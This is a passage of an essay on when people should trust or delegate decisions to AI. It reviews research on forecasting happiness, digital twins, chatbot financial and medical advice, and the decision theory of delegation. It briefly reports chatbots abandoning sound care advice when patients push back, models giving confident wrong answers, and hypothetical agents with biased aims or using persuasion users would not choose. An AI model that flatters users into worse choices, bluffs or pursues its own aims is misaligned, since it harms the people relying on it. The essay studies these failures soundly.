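Even when it is clear which of a user's preferences should count, an AI may be no better than the user at satisfying them. For the user with the job offer in another city, an AI might correctly predict that they will turn it down, predict how satisfied they would be after two years in each city, or give advice that leaves them better off than they would have been without it. A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A video feed can predict what its user will watch next without leaving them better off, and a doctor can predict how smoking will damage a patient's lungs but fail to get the patient to stop.

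Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can predict people's choices, probably because they can check those predictions within minutes. Checking a forecast of how someone's life will go can take years, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

### How well people forecast their own happiness

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have studied "affective forecasting", the prediction of one's own feelings, since the 1990s. They found that people usually know whether an event will please or upset them but overestimate how strongly and for how long. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be if they were given or denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a denial to make them much less happy for years. But among people who had already been through the decision, those denied tenure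 were about as happy as those who received it.

The people in that comparison might have differed in other ways. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided this problem in *Location, Location, Location* (2003) by studying a university that assigned students to halls of residence by lottery. Students expected to be much happier in a desirable hall than in an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were about equally happy. The students had thought mostly about buildings and locations, which varied a lot, and too little about their social lives, which were much the same everywhere. Someone considering a job in another city may likewise picture the new office and the skyline and forget that they will spend most evenings cooking dinner and answering messages.

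People's errors in predicting their own feelings may be smaller than they look. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event and later ask how they feel in general, which makes the forecasts look too extreme. Gilbert and Wilson replied that forecasts are too extreme even when the two questions match.

*The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether knowing about another person's experience helps people predict their own enjoyment. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's predictions were about half as far off, although most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide. An AI that has learned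 from thousands of accounts of moving to a new city might likewise predict a user's experience of the move better than the user can. But speed dates are short and fairly uniform, while people who move differ much more in what they leave behind, so other people's accounts may be a less reliable guide.

### What a coin toss can improve

The economist Steven Levitt tested whether people make good choices when they are torn. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), he set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant making no change. Visitors tossed more than 20,000 coins in a year, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. Nobody had to follow the result, but people who got heads were about 25% more likely to make the change. For important decisions, those who got heads were also happier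 after six months than those who got tails.

Because the coin was random, the two groups were alike at the start, so the difference in their happiness afterwards is evidence about the effect of changing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heads raised the share of people making a change from 40% to 50%, and raised the whole group's average happiness by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The coin changed the decisions of a tenth of the group. If it affected happiness in no other way, those people gained an average of one point.

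Levitt's volunteers came to the website because they were undecided, and many never answered the later surveys. Those who made a change may also have talked themselves into being pleased with it. But if the result is right, these people were too cautious on average, and a coin toss improved their decisions without using any information about them. An adviser could have done the same by telling everyone to go ahead. So when an AI's advice helps people, this doesn't prove that it understands them individually, because the advice may only counter a mistake that most of them share.

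### Formulas against experts

Formulas were outperforming human judgement at some kinds of prediction long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians and simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6–16%.

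Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the formula. Users know many facts like this about their own lives. The experts in these studies were also judging other people, so the results don't show how a formula would compare with people judging their own lives.

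### Predicting what someone will choose

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and answers or chooses as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy on a standard social survey. Twin-2K-500, which introduced a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's survey answers, reported 88%. Both figures are relative to how well people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. The Twin-2K-500 twins had a raw accuracy of 72%, compared with roughly 82% for people retaking the survey.

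Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

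| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model can score well on accuracy by guessing typical answers. If everyone answers 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 4 scores at least 0.83 but can't tell one person from another. Correlation is a better test of whether a model can tell people apart, because it measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also do so. The full twins had the highest correlation, but it was only about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between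 height and intelligence.

Later studies have found only small improvements. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried several newer models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, with most correlations on individual questions below 0.30. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, gained about 1.2 percentage points with two small GPT-5.4 models by reorganising each person's answers into a profile. Most of the gain came from describing the person's values, while describing how they reason added little. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found that giving models a person's social media posts did not consistently help them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. These studies used small or older models,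 so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

The twins also made fewer mistakes than their humans. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, the way to win most often is to bet on the likelier outcome every time. Every model did this, but only 30% of people did. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model. A twin that avoids its owner's mistakes doesn't imitate the owner well, but it could give useful advice. The betting task has a correct answer, so the twins were better at it. The vaccine scenario is less clear, since some people who refuse may really think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing.

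Few of these questions resemble a decision about how to live. The choices in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) come closer. About 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 read pairs of short biographies, which covered work, income, family, hobbies and age at death, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned before answering. That was more often than another person's choice did (61%), but less often than the person's own choice when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later (74%).

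GPT-5.4 achieved this mainly by predicting what most people want. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after setting aside random inconsistency, an average of 80% of people prefer the same life in each pair, and that the model identifies the majority's choice in 86–92% of pairs. Giving it a person's age, gender, marital status, number of children, and attitudes to things like work, money and risk made no meaningful difference. Its predictions would therefore usually be right for users who share the majority's preference and wrong for the one in five who don't. When a user is conscious, an AI can ask which life they prefer instead of predicting it.

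### Predicting how a life will go

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports a contest in which 160 teams used data on several thousand American families, from the birth of a child to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 variables and could use any machine-learning method. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

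The contest took place before modern language models, which can also read diaries and ask questions. But a better model would not help much if the missing information is about future events, such as a car accident or meeting an inspiring teacher, which data about a nine-year-old cannot include.

An adviser also needs to predict how the user's life would differ between two options. Suppose people who moved for work are happier than people who stayed. The move may have made them happier, or cheerful and confident people may be more willing to move. An AI that learns from their accounts will confuse the two explanations unless it also has data from a randomised experiment like Levitt's coin toss. Very few major life decisions have been randomised in this way.

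### Financial advice

Personal finance is a good area for testing advice because economists have a detailed theory of how people should manage money over a lifetime. Under this theory, people should build up savings while they work, hold a broad mix of shares, take less risk as they age and keep their spending fairly steady even when their income varies. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen to people who followed all of GPT-5.2's advice.

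The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. Then they simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to at most 90. For each simulated year, a program picked a message from a real person of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 gave advice, another model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulation drew that year's pay, job losses and market returns at random. The next year began with whatever money was left.

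The advice did well on the basics. About a third of the real respondents owned no shares, while nearly everyone in the simulation came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost all the simulated people had passed that amount by age 30. The advice did worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, income fell by about half and the advice was to cut spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. It rarely included rebalancing when rising or falling markets had changed people's mix of investments. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, which is much more cautious than the theory.

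Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated that this advice would be ideal only for someone patient enough to value a given amount of spending next year 3.4% more than the same amount now, a yearly discount factor of 1.034. Hardly anyone has such preferences. When the researchers wrote a detailed request, the factor fell to 0.99 and spending became steadier, although the failure to rebalance remained. Ordinary users write less detailed requests. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives the example of a user who asks where to invest $50 to start with and $25 a month after that.

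Messages from men, from people who knew more about finance and from people who had already used AI for financial advice also each led to about 5% more wealth at age 60. About two thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended holdings of diversified shares came from differences in what they wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical messages. People without experience of AI ended up with less wealth because they were advised to save less, but they had more to spend before then. Since the advice generally involves too much saving by the theory's own standard, some of them may have been better off.

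In Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026), de Silva says the AI's advice is better than the ways many people make financial decisions, such as talking to friends and family. The study did not test that comparison, but it showed that a general-purpose chatbot can recommend sounder financial choices than many people make. Results were similar with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model. The simulated people followed the advice every year for decades, which real people might not do, and a single round of advice would have raised share ownership by only 5–10 percentage points.

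### Why a knowledgeable model can give unhelpful advice

A model that can find the right answer on its own may still fail to help a user find it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest user study of chatbots for medical decisions by the general public, which found the chatbots less helpful than search engines. When the researchers gave medical scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the same scenarios with the same models named one only about a third of the time. These users left out symptoms and often failed to recognise the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

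Users can also talk a model out of good advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested this with 112 cases about the care of elderly people. By the fifth turn of a neutral conversation, models had switched their advice in 14.5% of cases. When the patient expressed a preference for an inferior option, they switched in 45.3%. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver expressed the preference. Patients who already lean towards the worse option are therefore the most likely to talk the AI out of good advice, even though they need it most.

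### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, directly tested whether personal advice from an AI makes people's lives better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers and relationships, answered some questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes to a chatbot, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

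The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they were doing.

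Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details raised the rate for personal problems from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings made no reliable difference. People were not much more careful when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed advice that a separate model rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed GPT-4o's advice.

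The well-being score combined questionnaires on topics including mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, and both groups had returned roughly to where they began. People whose advice was given with personal details scored slightly higher at the follow-up, by 0.05, than people whose advice was given without them, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

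People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. The same was true of advice about hobbies, though, so following advice may just be a sign that someone is ready to make changes. Serious harm was rare. A filter blocked potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and without it 22 people would have received at least one. Between 6% and 8% of participants got worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every condition.

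This trial is good evidence that many people can follow an AI's advice without becoming measurably happier, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless. Everyone in the study talked to GPT-4o, so nobody knows how either group would have compared with people who didn't talk to a chatbot. An average can also hide large benefits for a few people. Suppose one participant in twenty faced an important decision, and good advice raised that person's well-being by 0.5. The average would rise by 0.025, which is within the range the trial could not rule out. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge many decisions, because someone who resigns on good advice, for example, may be unhappy at first.

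A 2026 model might give better advice, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with one. Trials of specialised chatbots have found modest benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. Among the 173 people who responded a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the treatment group and 7.26 in the control group, a small difference. A small benefit is easier to detect here than in the UK trial because everyone had the same kind of problem and the questionnaire asked about it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students who used a well-being app about three and a half days a week. The app helped with positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger.

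Regular use of a general chatbot may do harm that isn't visible in a single session. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day were randomly chosen to give up AI assistants. Those people became less lonely and spent more time with others. This is little evidence about the quality of any particular answer, since a person could get excellent advice every evening and still be worse off for not having called a friend.

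### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Conscious users can weigh an AI's judgment about their lives against their own, but a patient in a coma can't, so someone else has to decide, usually a relative. In many countries, the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and the people who would decide for them guessed their answers correctly 68% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes such surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh, because random guesses about whether someone wants a treatment would be right about half the time. But if 70% of patients want a treatment, a stranger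 who always says yes will be right slightly more often than the average relative.

Rid and Wendler proposed using this kind of regularity in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their treatment preferences, then predict what a patient would want from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built a first version with data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. Its predictions were correct up to 70.6% of the time. That is about as accurate as relatives' predictions, although the two figures come from different people and different questions.

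Critics objected that even an accurate prediction from demographics doesn't respect the patient as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personal version that would use a language model trained on material by or about the patient. They have not yet completed a detailed prototype, but they cite the 85% accuracy of the interview-based twins as evidence that the idea could work. Peng and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their twins were given hundreds of personal answers and were hardly more accurate than models given only demographic facts.

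*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized model for predicting a patient's wishes is unnecessary if the patient wrote about those wishes, because the family can read what they wrote in context. If the patient didn't, the model is unhelpful because it will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. This seems right for the clearest cases, but a patient may have left scattered remarks over twenty years of emails about a grandmother's last months or a fear of dependence, and no relative at a bedside has time to find them. An AI could search for these passages and show them to the family, which would be useful even if it made no prediction.

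No method of predicting patients' preferences can be perfect, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never wakes up, and the illness may have changed a patient who recovers. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability.

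An AI has a much lower standard to meet when it chooses for an unconscious patient than for a conscious user, because it only has to know the patient's wishes better than a relative does, and relatives are right about two times in three. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that would avoid much of the guesswork by having the AI draft a person's instructions for future care while that person is still well enough to read them and cross out whatever is wrong.

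## When does expected value favour letting the AI decide?

A user usually has to decide whether to delegate before knowing what the AI will choose. So they have to judge, from what they know about its forecasts and aims, whether its choices will be better than their own on average. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions for this, which are very strict for delegating every decision but much easier to meet for delegating one kind of decision.

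### Delegating every decision

Start with an AI that has exactly the user's values and differs only in what it believes. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when someone should be willing to give such an adviser power of attorney over any decision whatever. Their answer is a condition called total trust. A user totally trusts an adviser if, on learning that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least t, the user would also expect it to be at least t. This has to hold for every quantity X and every number t:

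E_user[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

A user totally trusts an AI if, for any quantity X and any number t, learning only that the AI's estimate of X is t or more would make the user's own estimate t or more. X could be next year's rent, for example, or the value of an option to the user. Dorst and colleagues prove that a user should be willing to delegate every decision to the AI if and only if they totally trust it.

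The following example shows why delegation requires total trust. Suppose an AI will estimate an apartment's value at either 60 or 40, and the user thinks the apartment is worth 45 on average when the estimate is 60. The AI must choose between this apartment and another that is certainly worth 55. If its estimate is 60, it takes the first apartment, which the user expects to be worth only 45. The user would do better to take the second apartment every time. Any failure of total trust allows a choice like this, in which the value of the certain option lies between the AI's estimate and what the user would expect after hearing that estimate.

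The converse has a short proof when there are only two options, A and B. Let X be the amount by which A is better than B. The AI picks A when it expects X to be at least 0. A user who totally trusts the AI and knows only that it picked A would also expect X to be at least 0, and so would have no reason to overrule it. The same holds if it picks B. The proof is longer with three or more options.

A user can have total trust in an AI and still disagree with its estimates. Suppose a user thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working. If it will work, the AI is 90% confident that it will, and if it won't, the AI is 80% confident that it won't. A user who knows this and hears "90%" should become certain that the treatment will work. They then disagree with the AI's number but should still let it decide, because its estimate is closer to the truth than their initial 50%, whether or not the treatment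 will work.

Total trust also requires more than reliable answers to yes-or-no questions. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, the user thinks that three outcomes are 17%, 56% and 27% likely, and a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The user therefore expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The adviser might have any of three sets of beliefs, all of which make the gamble look profitable, so it would always accept. Yet this user trusts the adviser's probability for every event, in the sense that learning the adviser is at least 70% confident of something would make the user at least 70% confident too. A developer who has tested a model only on yes-or-no forecasts therefore hasn't shown that anyone should totally trust it.

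Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, for every quantity and by every reasonable measure of accuracy. No current AI comes close to meeting this standard, if only because users know much about their own lives that they have never told it.

People mostly trust advisers about particular subjects. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. *Local Trust*, a plain-language account of the theory, describes a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. When she is 75% confident of rain, a listener who knows her record becomes 70% confident. The listener would still rather let her place bets on the rain than bet without hearing her forecast, but it is better still for the listener to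 hear the forecast and then bet.

The same ranking applies to AI. If a user can hear the AI's forecast and make good use of it, deciding afterwards is at least as good as delegating, and sometimes better. But delegating saves effort and avoids the mistakes people make with good advice, which can be large, as Bean and colleagues' medical study showed.

### When the AI has different values

People often delegate to experts whose values differ from theirs. A financial adviser charges fees that clients would rather not pay, and a doctor may spend less time on a case than the patient would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. It evaluates a delegate by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its aims match the user's) and its reach (the range of options and situations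 open to it).

Delegating every decision to an AI provably requires near-perfect alignment. If a user would still prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, and the AI doesn't share that preference, it could choose wrongly between them. A user who is willing to delegate every decision must therefore expect to agree with the AI's whole ranking of options once they know its beliefs and aims. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that a wide enough variety of decisions could come up.

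This is a very strict standard. An agent that shares all of a user's values except for a slight fondness for one airline doesn't meet it, because it will eventually book the worse of two almost equally good flights. But that mistake would do the user little harm. Someone who delegates only travel bookings can use a looser standard and ask whether the agent's choices will be better than their own on average over the trips they are likely to take.

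### Better information against a bias

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. The user can open it and get what is inside, or leave it shut and get 0. A user choosing alone should open it, because the average is (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2.

The delegate has better information than the user because, before choosing, it looks into another box, which holds one of the two values that are not in the user's box. If it sees 8, for example, the user's box must hold −5 or 3 and is better left shut. But the delegate may also be biased. It may value opening the box at 4 more than the user does or 3 less, with equal probability.

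| The delegate sees | Average value of the user's box | No bias | Bias of +4 | Bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| User's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The delegate is equally likely to see each of the three values, so an unbiased delegate earns the user (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 2.33, which is more than the 2.00 from choosing alone. With a bias of +4 it always opens the box, and its information goes to waste. With a bias of −3 it avoids every −5 but misses half of the 3s and 8s. A user who doesn't know which bias the delegate has can expect the average of 2.00 and 1.83, or about 1.92, and should choose alone. (The paper reaches the same verdict with a different score. One of its printed totals for this example is wrong, but correcting it doesn't change the verdict.)

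A smaller bias, anywhere between −1.5 and +1, would leave all of the delegate's choices as they are in the unbiased column. The user also doesn't need to be sure that the delegate is unbiased. If it has no bias with probability p, and otherwise has one of the two larger biases, delegating yields 2.33p + 1.92(1 − p) on average, which is more than 2.00 once p is above 20%. So a user could reasonably delegate this decision to an agent that is probably misaligned, provided the stakes are as small as they are here.

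### Reach

The delegate in the box example has the same options as the user. An AI agent often has more, since it can read every apartment listing in a city or contact fifty employers in an afternoon. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this advantage by giving the delegate the same beliefs and values as the user but access to more boxes. The user will face one of three boxes, chosen at random. Opening the first would be worth 2 on average, the second 0 and the third −1.67. The user would leave the third shut, which is worth 0, and so can expect (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The delegate will face one of five boxes, which are the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5 on average. It can expect (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90.

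The user should therefore be willing to pay the delegate any fee below 1.23, even though the delegate is no better at choosing. In principle, reach can make up for almost any misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues point out that it could make sense to delegate even to an agent trying to harm the user, if the agent's worst option were better than the user's best.

An agent's wider range of actions can also leave the user worse off. The agent may enter high-stakes negotiations with other companies' agents that the user would never have begun, or use methods of persuasion the user wouldn't have thought of. A user can't judge such an agent only by how well it handles the decisions they used to make themselves.

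### The best-looking option

A further drawback of choosing from many options is that the one with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, much as the student with the top mark in an exam has usually had some luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. In the paper's main example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options are all worth exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten options it is 1.54, and with thirty about 2.

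The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because luck then has less influence on which one gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this were too optimistic, and they corrected them in 2007. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the overestimate averages 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the overestimate averages 0.21 and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time. The effect is also weaker if the same error affects every estimate, as when an agent misjudges rents across a whole city.

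If ten apartments are equally good, picking the one the agent has overestimated most does no harm. But the overestimate can mislead a user who compares that apartment with something they know well. Suppose each of the ten is worth 50 to the user and the agent's typical error is 5. The apartment it rates highest will seem to be worth about 57.7. A user whose present home is worth 55 will then move and lose 5 points.

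People make this mistake without AI too, and their estimates may be worse, but an agent that looks at more options is more likely to choose one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If apartments in the area are worth 50 on average, and their true values vary about as much as the agent's estimates err, the agent should move every estimate halfway back towards 50. The estimate of 57.7 then becomes about 53.9, and the user stays at home. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior expectations should come from. An AI with data on thousands of tenants could supply them for apartments, but comparable data may not exist for an unusual career. An agent that makes no correction fails total trust, because a user who hears its highest estimate should expect the true value to be lower.

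### Users who dislike risk

Both theorems assume that the user wants to maximise expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a reasonable person may instead give extra weight to how badly a choice could turn out. In Buchak's theory, a gamble with a chance p of a good result G and otherwise a bad result B is worth

B + r(p) × (G − B),

where r(p) reflects the person's attitude to risk. For someone who maximises expected value, r(p) is just p. For a cautious person it might be p². A 60% chance of 100, and otherwise 0, is then worth 0.36 × 100 = 36 instead of 60. This person would rather have 50 for certain, and would take the gamble only if the chance of success were above about 71%. An AI could know the true probability and exactly how much the person values each outcome, and still make the wrong choice for them by maximising expected value.

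Defenders of expected value reply that a person who dreads failure should give it a lower value, so that the calculation already includes the dread. They also point out that a person who faced this choice a hundred times and always took the 50 would end up with 5,000. Taking every gamble would bring in 6,000 on average, and more than 5,000 about 97% of the time if the gambles were independent. An agent that handles hundreds of small purchases can therefore reasonably ignore the user's caution about each one. Buchak's argument is stronger for decisions that people make once, such as whether to take a job in another city, because later gambles won't make up for a bad result. Before delegating a decision like that, a user should at least tell the agent how high a chance of success they require.

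### Guessing

An AI can know a great deal and still fail total trust if it guesses when it doesn't know the answer and sounds as sure as when it does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of both knowledge and the ability to recognise its limits, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. One of its measures, the "hallucination rate", is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test (2025), all but three models at that time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

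By autumn 2026 the leading models' rates differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on some settings. The same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

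Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and about one in eight of the answers it gave. With a hallucination rate of 4%, only about one in a hundred of its answers would have been wrong.

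The difference between an agent's confidence and its accuracy can determine whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose an agent is about to cancel a user's insurance because it believes another policy provides the same cover. If it is right, the user gains 1, and if it is wrong, the user loses 10. At 99% confidence, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so the agent should cancel. If statements made with that confidence are true only 87% of the time, the expected value is 0.87 − 1.30 = −0.43, so the agent should leave the policy alone. The test measures what models know without looking anything up. An agent with web access could check the policy first, but it will do so only if it recognises that it doesn't know what the policy covers.

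### A break-even rule

A user can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Delegate a decision if

better information + effort saved > misalignment + permanent mistakes + the value of deciding for oneself.

The expected gain from better information is the chance that the AI's knowledge changes the choice, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. Wider reach adds to this gain, and overestimates and guesses reduce it. The expected loss from misalignment is the chance that the AI's aims change the choice, multiplied by the average loss when they do. Both estimates assume that the user could later reverse a bad choice. The term for permanent mistakes is the extra loss when the user can't, and it counts only to the extent that the AI is more likely than the user to make such mistakes. The last term is whatever the user would give up to make the decision personally, which for many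 people is more than nothing, as the next section describes.

In the box example, the delegate's information adds 0.33 to the expected value and its bias subtracts 0.42, so the user should choose alone even if the other terms are zero. If the delegate has a 50% chance of being unbiased, the expected loss from bias falls to 0.21 and delegating is better by about 0.13. The user should still open the box if the pleasure of doing so is worth more than that to them.

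Here are two everyday decisions, with invented figures:

| | Switching energy supplier | Selling a house |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | 30% × $200 = $60 | 20% × $20,000 = $4,000 |
| Effort saved | $20 | $500 |
| Misalignment | 10% × $100 = $10 | 10% × $10,000 = $1,000 |
| Permanent mistakes | $0 | 5% × $60,000 = $3,000 |
| Deciding for oneself | $5 | $2,000 |
| Balance | $65 in favour | $1,500 against |

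The house seller can use the AI's information without delegating the sale. If the AI recommends a buyer and a price, and the seller reads the contract before signing, the seller keeps most of the $4,000 and avoids much of the risk. For large decisions, then, the user should compare delegation with taking the AI's advice as well as with deciding unaided. The AI's information is a much weaker reason to delegate when the alternative is taking its advice, because the user would have most of that information anyway.

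The hardest part is finding the right numbers. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly can learn them by delegating some decisions, making others personally and comparing the results. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise. Someone could let an AI agent choose their energy supplier for two years and then check the bills, but few people sell enough houses to find out whether an AI agent sells them well.

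## Is anything lost if the AI really does choose better?

The last term in the break-even rule, the value of deciding for oneself, is the hardest to quantify, and some people would set it at zero. The simplest way to test that is to assume everything else has gone well. The AI forecasts accurately, shares the user's values and works for nobody else, and the user is happy to let it decide. The user would have turned down the job in the other city, but the AI accepts it and the move goes well. If this user has lost anything, the loss must come from not having made the decision.

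### Living one's own life

John Stuart Mill's most familiar reason for leaving people alone, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that they know their own feelings and circumstances best. That argument fails if an AI really does choose better. His second argument applies even to people who choose badly. He thought that perception, judgement and moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that using them is a large part of what makes a human life worth having. He granted that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

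Part of Mill's concern was that unused faculties weaken, which a later section covers. The other part would apply even if they never weakened, but it supports making a good many choices rather than any particular one. A user who lets an agent pick the energy supplier and spends the evening helping to run a local school may exercise more judgement than before. Mill's argument has more force when an AI takes over most of the decisions that need judgement, or chooses the user's plan of life.

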